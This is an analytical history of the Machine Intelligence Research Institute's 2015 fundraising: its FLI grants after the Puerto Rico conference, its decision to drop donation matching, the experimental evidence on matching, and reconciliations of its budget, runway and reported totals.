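# The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2015 Winter Fundraiser

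## The Puerto Rico conference and the grants MIRI received

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. In December 2015 it asked its donors for between $150,000 and $6 million. The wide range reflects questions MIRI's staff had been asking all year about how fast the organisation could grow and who would pay for it. The year's first new money came through a grant programme that grew out of a conference in Puerto Rico in January.

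### MIRI at the start of 2015

MIRI worked on what its staff call AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Its staff were thinking of systems far more capable than any that existed in 2015, including ones that might redesign themselves. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) says the organisation's core goal since early 2013 had been to help create a research field around the technical side of this problem. Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director in June 2015, estimated in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* that fewer than five people had been working on alignment full-time twelve months earlier.

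MIRI began 2015 with three researchers: Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organisation. A fourth, Patrick LaVictoire, joined in March, but Soares soon moved into management, which brought the number back to three.

Their programme was mathematical. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, set out open problems about idealised reasoning systems and what would make them reliable, such as how a system should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not yet proved, or decide whether to trust a successor that reasons better than it does. Two shorter parts of the agenda covered designs that tolerate their makers' mistakes and ways of specifying goals.

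This kind of research was cheap, and MIRI ran on about $1 million a year. It raised $1,237,557 in 2014, much of it from a few donors. The Thiel Foundation alone gave about $250,000 that year, including $100,000 to match other people's gifts. An organisation in this position has to watch its runway, which is how long it could operate on the money it has. In July 2015 Soares thought MIRI could hire one more researcher, possibly two, and still have twelve months of runway.

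### San Juan, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014 and led by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, held its conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January. *Making a Difference*, FLI's annual report for 2015, puts the attendance at 79. The guests included the three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Tom Dietterich, president of the field's main scientific society; and Elon Musk. Four people came from MIRI: Yudkowsky, Soares, Katja Grace and Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director.

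According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the programme covered topics from labour economics to the law of self-driving cars. MIRI's subject came up on Sunday afternoon, in a session on whether an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which machines improve machines, was science or fiction. Musk and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave talks in that session, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel.

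MIRI was already connected to the conference through Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who paid for it. He had provided part of the matching funds for MIRI's 2014 summer fundraiser.

FLI barred journalists and forbade participants to share one another's remarks without permission, so there is little public record of the discussions. Soares wrote that he arrived prepared for objections to the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk, but found a "rapidly-formed consensus" that hard problems lay ahead. He published that account the day before MIRI opened a fundraiser, which is a reason to read it with some care.

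The open letter that followed is better evidence, because people signed it. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, counted over 70 signatories on 11 January, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted more than 8,600 by the end of the year. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, three of the leading figures in machine learning, along with five people from MIRI. The letter's text, in FLI's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild enough that one could sign it without believing anything in particular about superintelligence. Signatories agreed that research on making AI robust and beneficial was important and timely, and that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

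The letter was accompanied by a longer document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, in which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) thanked Muehlhauser, among many others, for comments. In its December appeal, MIRI (2015) described the document as "drawing heavily on MIRI's work". That seems fair for some of the long-term research it proposes. Russell and colleagues discuss how to verify a system that rewrites itself many times. They note that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot, in the obvious way, confirm the accuracy of a similar system without becoming inconsistent. MIRI's researchers had been working on this problem. But the short-term priorities include unemployment, liability for car makers, autonomous weapons and privacy, none of which was on MIRI's agenda.

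On 15 January Musk pledged $10 million to FLI for a research programme and gave the letter as the reason. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in the announcement, which *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) reproduced.

### How the grant round worked

FLI called for proposals a week later. It planned to spend about $6 million of Musk's gift in this first round and keep the remaining $4 million for whichever areas turned out most promising. The two main kinds of award in the Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) were roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for a research project of up to three years, and $500,000 to $1.5 million to set up a centre for AI policy. Work that only made AI more capable was ineligible. Applicants sent a short proposal by 1 March, and FLI invited the better ones to send a full one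 by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals, and a panel ranked them in late June by expected benefit per dollar.

Nearly 300 applicants requested a total of $105 million. On 1 July FLI announced 37 winners and a total of about $7 million, Revathi Kumar (2015) reported for the institute in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. Sources differ on the exact total. FLI's annual report gives $7.1 million, but the 37 awards itemised in it add up to about $6.7 million, and a later FLI web page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. "About $7 million" is safe enough as the amount the funders made available, but not as the sum paid out.

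Musk gave $6 million, and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, gave the remaining $1,186,000, mainly because there were more good proposals than Musk's money would cover. Open Philanthropy also saw this as the first formal call for proposals in the field and wanted it to go well, partly so that rejections would not discourage capable academics from working on AI safety again.

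Musk had also required FLI to pay the money out evenly, $2 million a year for three years. A $100,000 grant to a one-year project would use up $100,000 of the first year's allowance and leave the same amount unspent in each of the next two years. FLI could therefore spend the whole $6 million only if every project ran for three years at a steady rate. Open Philanthropy's contribution had no such condition, so it could pay for the shorter projects. Open Philanthropy's staff also persuaded some applicants to spread their budgets over a longer period.

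Open Philanthropy worried that the research might turn out to be useless, which it considered a risk of the whole field at that stage. It also saw a risk that more attention to AI risk would lead to clumsy regulation, though on balance it expected the opposite. It thought some of the winners would probably have found money elsewhere. Its staff also complained that the timetable was rushed and that finalists were told requests under $100,000 stood a better chance. They suspected that this advice had reduced budgets and perhaps deterred some strong applicants, and that it might partly explain why deep learning, then the fastest-moving part of AI, was under-represented among the winners.

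In a review a year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy estimated that about eight of the 37 had been below the cut-off when it decided to contribute. It also thought that eight awards had gone to people or organisations who would have been somewhat likely to do similar work anyway and who belonged to the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. It named none of them. MIRI is an obvious candidate for the second group because it drew much of its support from that community, but this is a guess.

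### MIRI's share

Four of the 37 awards involved MIRI, and only two of them were its own.

| Subject | Amount | Lead investigator | MIRI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Agent Foundations agenda | $250,000 over three years | Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Recipient |
| AI Impacts | $49,310 | Katja Grace, MIRI | Recipient, for this project only |
| Learning human preferences | $227,212 | Owain Evans, Oxford | Collaborator |
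| Self-reference in a theorem prover | $36,750 | Ramana Kumar, Cambridge | Collaborator and administrator of the money |

The $250,000 was for workshops and a few person-years of research. In the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests*, Fallenstein's team compared the plan to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 derivation of the equation for a rocket's motion under ideal conditions, long before anyone could build a rocket for spaceflight. They meant to make similarly simplified models of AI systems, such as a model of a "corrigible" agent, which has no incentive to resist when its programmers try to fix its goals.

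For the AI Impacts project, Grace used historical data and other evidence to study when advanced AI might arrive and what it might do. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) expected the FLI money to last a year from September 2015 and, together with a smaller grant from Oxford, to pay for one part-time researcher.

The two collaborations connected MIRI to university research. Evans worked with Jessica Taylor, who was about to join MIRI, on algorithms that could infer people's preferences from their behavior, even though people often behave irrationally. Ramana Kumar and Fallenstein set out to make a proof checker reason about systems like itself, which was the practical side of the Gödel problem.

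### Reconciling the amounts

Over the following year MIRI published several figures for this money that appear to disagree. In July 2015 MIRI announced that it had won $299,310, the sum of its own two awards. In its review of 2015, MIRI (2016) reported receiving $166,943 from FLI during the year and expecting about $80,000 in each of the next two years. That totals roughly $327,000, more than it had won.

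Kumar's grant accounts for most of the difference. FLI normally sent an award to the lead investigator's institution, which would have been Cambridge, but MIRI administered this one and counted it in its own receipts. Adding $36,750 to $299,310 gives $336,060. The remaining gap of about $9,000 could come from rounding the later payments down to $80,000.

The 2015 figure also makes sense if FLI paid the two small grants at once and the large one in three yearly parts:

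$83,333 + $49,310 + $36,750 = $169,393

That is within $2,500 of what MIRI recorded, and it leaves $83,333 for each of the next two years, close to the "about $80,000" MIRI expected. The schedule is inferred from the totals, but it fits Open Philanthropy's remark that FLI issued its multi-year awards as a series of one-year grants. The "about $170k" in MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016) is the same income, rounded.

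In December 2015 MIRI told donors that FLI grants would cover about $100,000 of its 2016 budget, which excluded AI Impacts. Only about $80,000 was due to arrive that year, and the difference is probably because a budget counts spending rather than receipts. The grant period began in September 2015, so MIRI would still have had some of the first payments at the start of 2016. If it spread Kumar's grant over twelve months, for instance, about $24,500 of that grant would fall in 2016. Adding a year's worth of the main award brings the total to about $108,000. MIRI gave no breakdown, so this is only one possible calculation.

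### Were they "some of the largest grants"?

MIRI's December appeal claimed more than one of the largest grants, which is half right. On FLI's list, Bostrom's new policy research centre received by far the most, $1.5 million, more than a fifth of all the money itemised. Next are Russell with $342,727, Francesca Rossi of Padua with $275,000 and Percy Liang of Stanford with $255,160. MIRI's $250,000 grant ties for fifth with an award to Stefano Ermon, also of Stanford. It was twice the median award, and no recipient outside a university got more, so it was certainly among the largest. MIRI's other grant, for AI Impacts, was the fourth smallest of the 37. The claim to more than one is accurate only if it also counts Evans's grant, which was the seventh largest but went to Oxford.

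The grants were also not large compared with MIRI's other income. The main award was worth about $83,000 a year to an organisation that had been raising $1 million. Peter Thiel stopped giving in 2015, and MIRI's total funding from FLI that year was about two thirds of what the Thiel Foundation had given the year before. The conference probably mattered more than the grants because of what it led MIRI's staff to expect. Shortly after returning from San Juan, they concluded that money for their field would soon be easier to find, and they started preparing to grow. When MIRI announced the grants in July, it told its donors in the same post that it would ask them for more money within weeks.

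## The summer 2015 drive and the decision to drop matching

The appeal opened in mid-July. In each of the previous few summers, MIRI had run a matching fundraiser, in which large donors promise to add a set amount for each dollar that other people give. Those drives had gone well, but Soares dropped the format for this one.

### How a match works

MIRI's winter 2013 drive is a good example because its matching terms were unusually generous. According to MIRI (2013), the investor Peter Thiel would add one dollar for every dollar given by 15 January 2014, or three dollars for every dollar from a "new large donor". This meant someone who had previously given MIRI less than $5,000 in total and now gave or pledged at least $5,000. Thiel capped his contribution at $250,000.

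If a new donor gave $5,000, Thiel added $15,000 and MIRI received $20,000. If the donor gave $4,999, Thiel added only $4,999 and MIRI received $9,998, so the last dollar increased MIRI's total by more than $10,000. Money from an employer's matching scheme counted towards the $5,000 threshold, so some people could reach it by giving $2,500, and MIRI would receive eight times that amount. Thiel matched established supporters only one to one, so a $10,000 gift from one of them brought in another $10,000. It would have taken $250,000 in ordinary gifts to exhaust his offer, but only about $83,000 from new large donors.

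The offer ran out early, and comments under the appeal show that it influenced some people. One donor gave exactly $5,000 because of the three-to-one terms and said he was borrowing the money from his expected future donations to MIRI. Another, who usually gave only to MIRI, switched to the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation that works with MIRI, once Thiel's money was used up. The match therefore affected the timing of one donation and the recipient of another, but neither case shows that anyone gave more to charity overall.

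The arithmetic also holds only if Thiel's donation depended on other people's. If he would have given MIRI $250,000 anyway, the newcomer's $5,000 added only $5,000. MIRI did not say in its appeal what would happen to any unmatched part of the $250,000.

### Why Soares gave it up

In MIRI's July announcement, Soares gave two reasons for dropping matching. Most of the large donors were happy to give whether or not smaller donors matched them, and matching drew attention to how large and small donors interacted, when he wanted people to think about what the money would do. He granted that a match excites donors and a deadline creates urgency, but noted that the charity evaluator GiveWell and Ben Kuhn, who writes on effective altruism, had expressed scepticism about how well matching works.

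GiveWell's objection was largely about honesty. In *Why you shouldn't let "donation matching" affect your giving*, from December 2011, GiveWell explained that it could easily have offered a match, because several donors were planning six-figure gifts and would almost certainly have agreed to present them as matching funds. But those donors were going to give anyway, so telling the public that it could double its money would have been misleading. GiveWell called this illusory matching and guessed that it was the norm.

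GiveWell accepted that a donation match could be real. In what it called coordination matching, a funder who wants a project to happen might offer $100,000 on condition that the charity raises the other $900,000. GiveWell thought this was rare, partly because it is hard to advertise: every $9 donated brings in only $1, and only if the charity raises the full amount. In "influence matching", a funder withholds money unless others give, in order to steer their giving. Each dollar donated then does bring in another, but GiveWell still advised donors to ignore the match, because responding rewards the tactic and teaches funders to attach conditions to gifts they would otherwise have made freely.

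Some readers disagreed. Vipul Naik argued that such a funder pays in full for whatever influence the match buys, like a supplier who offers a charity half-price goods. GiveWell conceded the short-run gain but thought the damage to incentives might outweigh it. Guy Srinivasan, who had put up part of the matching fund for an earlier drive by the Singularity Institute (MIRI's former name), had made his match truly conditional by promising to spend any leftover money on partying. GiveWell thought this sounded like extortion, and pointed out that he would have no reason to make the threat if enough donors refused to respond to it.

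GiveWell later offered matches itself. In 2020 a GiveWell staff member wrote that the organisation looked at matching donors' giving histories and talked to the donors to judge whether they would have supported GiveWell or its recommended charities anyway. This did not satisfy Jeff Kaufman, who quoted GiveWell's own 2011 argument in response in *GiveWell donation matching*.

The charge of illusory matching is the serious one for MIRI, and Soares came close to admitting it. In a version of the appeal for the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that donors who would normally supply matching funds were giving directly to the drive (Soares, 2015). If they were willing to do that, their earlier matches had probably not depended much on other people's gifts.

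*Results from a survey of people's views on donation matching*, Kuhn's small survey of donors, found that matches persuade people mostly by creating urgency and showing that somebody else supports the charity, and that the size of the match matters little. A "challenge", in which a large donor gives unconditionally and dares others to follow, has the same advantages without the misleading promise. Kuhn thought it would work just as well, but he wanted field experiments to check.

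No known source links the change of format to Thiel's withdrawal as a donor. MIRI's review of 2015 mentions his "discontinuation of support in 2015" as one cause of a fall in money from returning donors, but it does not say when in the year he stopped. If Soares's remark about potential matching donors is right, MIRI had not run out of them.

### What experiments have found

There was already good evidence that a match can raise giving. *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (Karlan and List, 2007) reports an experiment in which an American civil liberties group wrote to 50,083 past donors in August 2005. Two thirds of the letters, chosen at random, offered a match of one, two or three dollars for each dollar given. Within a month, 1.8% of people who got the ordinary letter gave, compared with 2.2% of those offered a match, an increase of 22%. The average amount raised per letter rose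 19%, from 81 cents to 97 cents, not counting the matching money. The average gift did not grow, so the gain came from more people giving. Raising the match ratio had no detectable effect. The letters brought in 94 cents each at one to one, $1.03 at two to one and 94 cents at three to one.

The match letters raised $32,294, about $5,100 more than the same number of ordinary letters would have. At the advertised ratios, the matching donors owed about $64,600. Whether those donors would have given that money anyway therefore matters much more to the charity than the additional gifts do.

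Later experiments mostly agree. *Matching Subsidies and Voluntary Contributions*, a literature review by Epperson and Reif (2019), found that a match usually raises what people give from their own pockets, or at least does not lower it. In the field, ratios above one to one added nothing overall. The review also found no clear advantage for matching over simply announcing a large donor's gift. Rondeau and List (2008), in *Matching and Challenge Gifts to Charity*, had found that an unconditional challenge gift raised donations in the field while a matching gift did not. That fits Kuhn's suggestion fairly well.

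The most recent synthesis has a more impressive headline number. Clochard, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving*, combined 137 estimates from 26 experimental papers. They measured elasticity, the percentage change in what a charity receives divided by the percentage change in the price of giving. The price is what it costs a donor to get one dollar to the charity, so a one-to-one match cuts it from a dollar to 50 cents. The average elasticity under matching was −2.44. However, a one-to-one match that changed nobody's behaviour would already score −2, because the matching money alone doubles what the charity receives:

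100% ÷ −50% = −2

The match itself may therefore account for much of the headline number. Clochard and colleagues also found signs that weak results go unpublished. Correcting for this moved their overall average, which covers tax-style rebates as well as matches, from −1.75 to −1.12.

These findings are hard to apply to MIRI. Karlan and List left out past donors of more than $1,000, and their match worked best on people who had previously given less than $35, whereas MIRI's summer donors gave about $2,400 on average. Clochard and colleagues excluded matches with thresholds, and Thiel's special rate applied only to gifts of $5,000 or more. Results for committed supporters also conflict. In one experiment that Epperson and Reif reviewed, a match made an organisation's current members less likely to give, but in another, it worked better on people who had already given that year.

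The nearest thing to a test on rich donors is an experiment reported in Levin, Levitt and List's *A Glimpse into the World of High Capacity Givers* (2016). It covered 5,675 potential donors to the University of Chicago's business school, nearly all of them alumni. The school estimated that the median person could give more than $25,000 a year. In autumn 2009 the researchers offered some of them a match until the end of the year and others a signed book, an invitation to a talk, or both. Over the next three and a half years, people who got any of these offers gave on average over $8,000 more each than those who got a plain letter. About half of that difference came from a single $10 million gift, made after the match had expired. The match had little effect while it was open. The researchers could not rule out luck, and they call their evidence "suggestive" in the journal version, *A Glimpse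 into the world of high capacity givers* (2023).

The experiments gave MIRI little reason to expect a match to raise much more from its larger donors, but they cannot show whether MIRI lost anything by dropping matching.

### Five targets

In place of a match, MIRI (2015) offered a list of what it would do with different amounts of money.

| Target | MIRI's name for it | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | Continued growth | Keep all current work going and hire one to three more researchers |
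| $500,000 | Accelerated growth | Expand to about ten core researchers and start side projects |
| $1.5 million | Taking MIRI to the next level | Hire a recruiter to seek out top mathematicians and make better job offers |
| $3 million | Bolstering our fundamentals | Strengthen basic operations, hold conferences and programming tournaments, and start to lengthen the runway |
| $6 million | A new MIRI | Start further research teams that take different approaches to alignment |

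The plans for the two lowest targets were the most concrete. With two researchers about to join, MIRI would have a team of five and about a year's runway. According to MIRI's *Targets 1 and 2* (2015), MIRI would use the first $250,000 to expand the team to between six and eight without shortening that runway, mainly by hiring the best people from its summer workshops. Soares thought the team could soon grow to about ten at most without a much bigger recruiting effort.

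The $500,000 plan also included one or two specialists in type theory, a field between mathematics and computer science. They would build tools for writing programs that can inspect and check other programs in the same language. These tools would let MIRI's researchers use working code to study self-trusting systems, which they had until then studied mostly through equations. A second project would pay professors to spend the summer at MIRI.

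The $6 million plan was much vaguer. When the programmer Wei Dai asked what the new approach would be, Soares replied that MIRI had not decided. One candidate was Paul Christiano's idea of reducing the alignment problem to making reliable predictions about human behaviour. Another was choosing projects that would appeal to mainstream AI or security researchers.

MIRI kept whatever it raised, whether or not it reached its targets, and adjusted its plans to fit. A Kickstarter campaign, by contrast, collects nothing unless it reaches its goal, so each pledge depends on the others. MIRI's approach avoided the problem of illusory matching, but donors had to trust that the plans would change with the money. Some liked the approach. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum found that it clarified what a donation might achieve, and another donor, on the forum LessWrong, gave $540 specifically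 to help reach the type theory goal.

### The result

MIRI passed its first target with four weeks of the six-week drive left and its second before the final week. In *MIRI's 2015 Summer Fundraiser!*, Soares (posting on LessWrong as So8res, 2015) reported a final total of $631,957 from 263 donors, the most MIRI had ever raised in one drive. MIRI later gave the total as $632,011, probably because of routine corrections. The total was well short of the $1.5 million target.

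MIRI went ahead with the side projects but changed them. In mid-2016 it was still advertising for a type theorist, and an intern was doing the work in the meantime. The visiting scholars programme had become a three-week series of talks and discussions with more than fifty researchers.

Donors whom MIRI calls "large" also gave more in 2015. They provided 31% of its contributions, up from 26% in 2014, which is a rise from roughly $320,000 to $490,000 based on MIRI's totals. The remarks accompanying these percentages do not define "large" in dollars, so the figures do not show how much gifts of $5,000 to $50,000 grew. The figures also cover the whole year, including the winter drive.

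Malo Bourgon, who wrote the review, considered the new format a success. It may have worked, but a single drive cannot show how much the format contributed. Interest in AI risk had risen sharply after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the Puerto Rico conference and Musk's donation, so MIRI might have set a record even with matching. MIRI's new director and the posts it published for the drive explaining its work and plans could also have persuaded people to give under any format. The total also includes money from donors who would previously have provided matching funds, so a fair comparison would add those funds to earlier drives' totals.

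With so few donors, chance greatly affects the total. One person's $25,000 and $6,000 from an employer together made up about 5% of the total. An anonymous donor gave MIRI a one-time gift of $219,000 in 2015. MIRI has not specified when, but if the gift came during the summer drive, it was more than a third of everything raised.

Some matching continued. Partway through the drive, a donor who had already given about $15,000 offered to match the next five gifts of exactly $1,001, saying that MIRI was unlikely to get the money soon otherwise. Other donors made all five gifts. In December, a poker player made MIRI a larger offer.

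## The winter drive: targets, budget, matching and result

MIRI ran its winter drive from 1 December 2015 to the end of the month. Soares kept the summer format of funding targets without donation matching, but cut the number of targets from five to four.

| Target | MIRI's name for it | Plan | Months of planned spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | Holding steady | Continue all current work and keep the runway from shrinking in early 2016 | 1 |
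| $450,000 | Maintaining MIRI's growth rate | Go ahead with growth more confidently, do more academic outreach and spend less staff time on fundraising | 3 |
| $1 million | Bigger plans, faster growth | Recruit much more actively and take on new research projects | 6.6 |
| $6 million | A new MIRI | Branch out from the current agenda into other approaches to alignment | 39 |

The lower summer targets were tied to plans that an outsider could check, such as a research team of a certain size. MIRI described the winter targets more in terms of its staff's confidence. At $450,000, they would be "much more confident" that their planned growth was sustainable. At $1 million, MIRI would conclude that its donors' support was stronger than it had thought, and would scale up its plans. The drive was therefore partly a way of measuring support. That makes sense for an organisation deciding whether to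 hire permanent staff, since it must keep paying them after one month's gifts are spent. But it made it hard for donors to tell afterwards whether MIRI had followed its plans.

MIRI said that if it raised $450,000, it might skip its next summer drive. It missed that target but still skipped the summer drive. According to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), it held a single drive in 2016, from mid-September to the end of October.

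### The budget

MIRI based its targets on planned spending of about $1,825,000 over the next twelve months, not counting money earmarked for AI Impacts.

| Category | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Existing research staff and contracted researchers | $700,000 | 38% |
| New research staff | $150,000 | 8% |
| Administrators | $475,000 | 26% |
| Costs of doing business | $250,000 | 14% |
| Research events | $250,000 | 14% |

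The $150,000 for new researchers was the least certain item, because it depended on when they started work. Slightly over $100,000 of the business costs was rent, because MIRI was moving to a larger office that month. It spent $69,204 on premises in 2015, according to Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a transcript of MIRI's tax filing for that year. The events money was for workshops, fellows programmes and staff retreats.

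Administrators and business costs together came to $725,000, or 40% of the budget. That is a lot for a research group, but MIRI also classed about 40% of its 2015 spending as management. It told donors that these costs would not need to grow much as the research team expanded. The categories were a little fuzzy, because Soares counted as an administrator but spent some of his time on research and hoped to spend more.

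MIRI's budget for 2016 was about 10% higher than its 2015 spending. It was more than 80% higher than the roughly $1 million a year that MIRI told donors it had generally raised and spent, but most of that increase had already happened in 2015. Spending rose from $947,787 in 2014 to $1,652,563 in 2015, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a summary of its tax filings. The underlying increase for 2016 may have been somewhat larger than 10%, because the 2015 spending included $171,459 in legal fees, and the published budget had no separate line for these.

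MIRI spent $1,764,736 in 2016, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2024), about 3% less than it had budgeted. The comparison is not exact, because the filing covers all of MIRI's spending and the budget left out AI Impacts.

### The runway

The monthly cost follows directly:

$1,825,000 ÷ 12 ≈ $152,000

The first target would therefore pay for about one month of spending and the second for about three. The $6 million target would have covered more than three years at this rate, though MIRI would have used it to grow. The $100,000 or so that MIRI expected from FLI grants would cover roughly three weeks. MIRI had to find the other $1,725,000 from donors and grants it had not yet won.

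MIRI said that it would have a twelve-month runway on 1 January. It would then need to take in $152,000 a month to keep the runway at that length. Reaching the "holding steady" target would therefore have maintained the runway for about a month. MIRI did not promise more than that, since it spoke only of "early 2016". It also did not say whether the twelve months already included the gifts it expected in December.

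Soares's statement in January that MIRI had "over a year of runway" was fair, judging by a rough check against its tax filing. At the end of 2015 MIRI had $2,227,314 in cash, savings and publicly traded securities, enough for between fourteen and fifteen months of the planned budget. However, it classed $426,798 of its net assets as temporarily restricted, meaning that donors had limited how or when it could use them. The length of the runway therefore depends on how much of the restricted money is counted, and excluding all of it leaves just under twelve months.

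The filing also shows that MIRI's income in 2015 exceeded its spending by only $6,794. Without the winter drive's money, MIRI would have run a deficit of more than $300,000, even though 2015 was its best fundraising year so far, apart from any earlier year with an unusually large gift.

### The poker player's match

MIRI had announced the drive without matching, but then got a match through Raising for Effective Giving (REG), a charity that asks poker players to pledge a small part of their winnings to organisations it considers effective. Aceso Under Glass' *2015 donations* (2015) reports a $5,000 gift to REG that year. The blogger was generally sceptical of charities that raise money for other charities, but gave partly because REG's mission was so specific.

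During the drive, REG told MIRI that a poker player known as Ferruell would match gifts to MIRI dollar for dollar if they were made through REG's website in the next two days. Ruairi Donnelly, REG's executive director, then explained that the match had already been running quietly for a while. Ferruell had wanted to try it among Russian poker players first. He had not declared a limit, though those involved understood it to be in the tens of thousands of dollars. When donations slowed, Liv Boeree, a poker player and REG ambassador, publicised the offer on Twitter. Ferruell then confirmed that he would match up to $50,000. By that point, roughly $30,000 had come in.

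That left room for about $20,000 more in matched gifts. If donors used all of it, MIRI would have received $100,000, half from them and half from Ferruell. If they gave nothing more, it would have received about $60,000. These sums would be 30% and 18% of the lowest figure MIRI published for the drive, so the match was a substantial part of the result if MIRI counted all of the money toward it. MIRI probably counted at least some, because the January newsletter reproduced by McCaleb and Bensinger (2016) mentions "some surprise matching donors" among the people who gave. The plural suggests that Ferruell was not the only one, but the newsletter doesn't name them.

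No published figure shows how much the match raised. MIRI reported at least $137,023 in 2015 from REG and from grants by the affiliated Effective Altruism Foundation. It thought REG's support was closer to $200,000, counting gifts that donors made directly on REG's advice. Both figures cover the whole year, so they don't show how much came in during the few weeks in December.

It is also unclear whether Ferruell would have given the money anyway, which was GiveWell's main worry about matching. He started with other poker players and set no firm limit, as someone might when trying to get friends to donate, which is some evidence that he would not have given all of it. This looks more like GiveWell's "influence matching" than a large gift presented as a match. But Ferruell never said publicly what he would do with any part of the $50,000 that donors did not match.

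Two years later, MIRI joined nine other groups in a $1 million matching challenge that REG supported, according to *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* (2017). The earlier episode had not turned MIRI against matching, and it does not show that Soares had ruled it out on principle.

### Three results for one drive

MIRI published three different totals for the winter drive. The January newsletter reported $351,411 from 176 people, and Soares's announcement on 12 January reported $351,298 from 175 donors. MIRI's review of the year, published in July, listed $328,148 and did not include the number of donors.

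All three totals are more than twice the first target. MIRI missed the second target, $450,000, by about $99,000 on the January figures and about $122,000 on the July figure. The drive raised enough to cover a little over two months of planned spending.

The two January totals differ by $113 and one donor, so removing a single $113 gift, perhaps a duplicate, would reconcile them. The later drop of $23,150 is harder to explain. MIRI warns in its review that the figures may not match earlier ones because it often makes "small corrections" to its contributions data. But it revised the summer total by only $54 and the winter total by almost 7%.

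One possible cause is money that donors had promised but not yet paid. According to MIRI's *2014 winter matching challenge* (2014), monthly pledges and employers' matching gifts counted towards the previous winter's total. If MIRI did the same in 2015, some of the money in its January figure may have arrived in 2016 or not at all. MIRI could also have moved some gifts from the drive to its other income. MIRI did not explain the change, so both explanations are speculative.

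Soares put the average for winter drives over the previous five years at $250,000. The 2015 drive still beat that by 41% using his total for the drive and by 31% using the July total. He did not say whether the average included matching funds, which matters because a match was to double the $100,000 that 83 donors gave in the 2014 winter drive. The 2015 drive had more than twice as many donors, but MIRI had deliberately set a low goal in 2014 after raising more money than usual before December.

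A good part of what MIRI raised in December 2015 might have come without a drive. In December 2016 it ran no winter drive and received about $430,000, more than in December 2015 or December 2014. But MIRI's autumn 2016 drive had fallen short of its $750,000 goal, which may have led supporters to make up the difference, and several people in the field had publicly recommended giving to MIRI. MIRI also thought that some of its existing donors had waited until the end of the year.

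### Two totals for 2015

The reported totals for the whole year differ by much more. In January, Soares wrote that MIRI had received about $1.3 million in grants and contributions, while the July review listed $1,584,109.

| Source of money | January 2016 | July 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Summer drive | about $630,000 | $632,011 |
| Winter drive | $351,298 | $328,148 |
| FLI grants | about $170,000 | $166,943 |
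| Everything else | about $150,000 | $457,007 |
| Total | about $1.3 million | $1,584,109 |

MIRI did not publish the $457,007 figure, which is the July total minus the other three July amounts. The difference of roughly $283,000 between the two totals therefore comes from the figure for MIRI's other income, which tripled between January and July, and not from the drives or the FLI grants.

MIRI had raised about $1.24 million in 2014, so its fundraising grew 28% in 2015 according to the July total, but only about 5% according to the January one. Soares wanted MIRI to be taking in close to $2 million a year by mid-2017. It seemed to be about $700,000 short of that based on the January total, and a little over $400,000 short based on the July total.

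The higher total is better supported. MIRI reported contributions of $1,584,114 on its 2015 tax return, within $5 of the figure in its own review. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page lists an independent accountant's review of the 2015 accounts, which is a less thorough check than an audit. California law first required MIRI to have an audit for 2016, when it raised more than $2 million.

MIRI's review also mentions its switch in 2014 to accrual accounting, which lets an organisation record a gift when the donor commits to it, even if the money arrives later. MIRI gave this as a reason for caution when comparing 2015 with years before the switch, but did not say that it explained the difference from the January total. The switch required a one-off adjustment of $663,840, which MIRI spread over four years. The 2015 tax return lists that year's share, $165,960, as a change in net assets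 separate from contributions, so it cannot have inflated the contributions figure.

An unpaid pledge is a more promising explanation. At the end of 2015 MIRI was owed $219,000 in pledges and grants, up from none a year earlier. It also reported an anonymous one-time gift of exactly that amount for 2015. If the donor had committed the money but not yet paid it, Soares might have left it out in January, while the accounts would still have included it. The pledge would then account for more than three quarters of the difference, and the gift would not have been part of the summer drive's total.

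This explanation has problems. No published record shows that the $219,000 owed to MIRI was the anonymous gift. MIRI was also still owed $219,000 in pledges and grants at the end of 2016, which would be a long delay for a gift it had described as a contribution in 2015. And its other receivables fell by about $185,000 during 2015. If some of that was money promised in 2014 and paid in 2015, it would have raised a simple count of cash received, which makes a low January total harder to explain.

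Some of the rest may be money for AI Impacts. The July total included $80,480 earmarked for that project, about $31,000 more than its FLI grant, and Soares may not have counted the extra as MIRI's own income. Adding it to the $219,000 gives about $250,000, which leaves about $33,000 unexplained. Part of that could be rounding in the January figures.

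## MIRI's case for growth and how it held up

With about a year's runway, MIRI was asking donors to fund faster growth rather than survival. During the summer drive, a LessWrong reader had commented that MIRI had enough money to run and to grow, but was describing the money to grow even faster as a need. A MIRI staff member replied that Soares had not used the word "need" but that the summary was otherwise right. The winter appeal therefore depended on showing why faster growth mattered.

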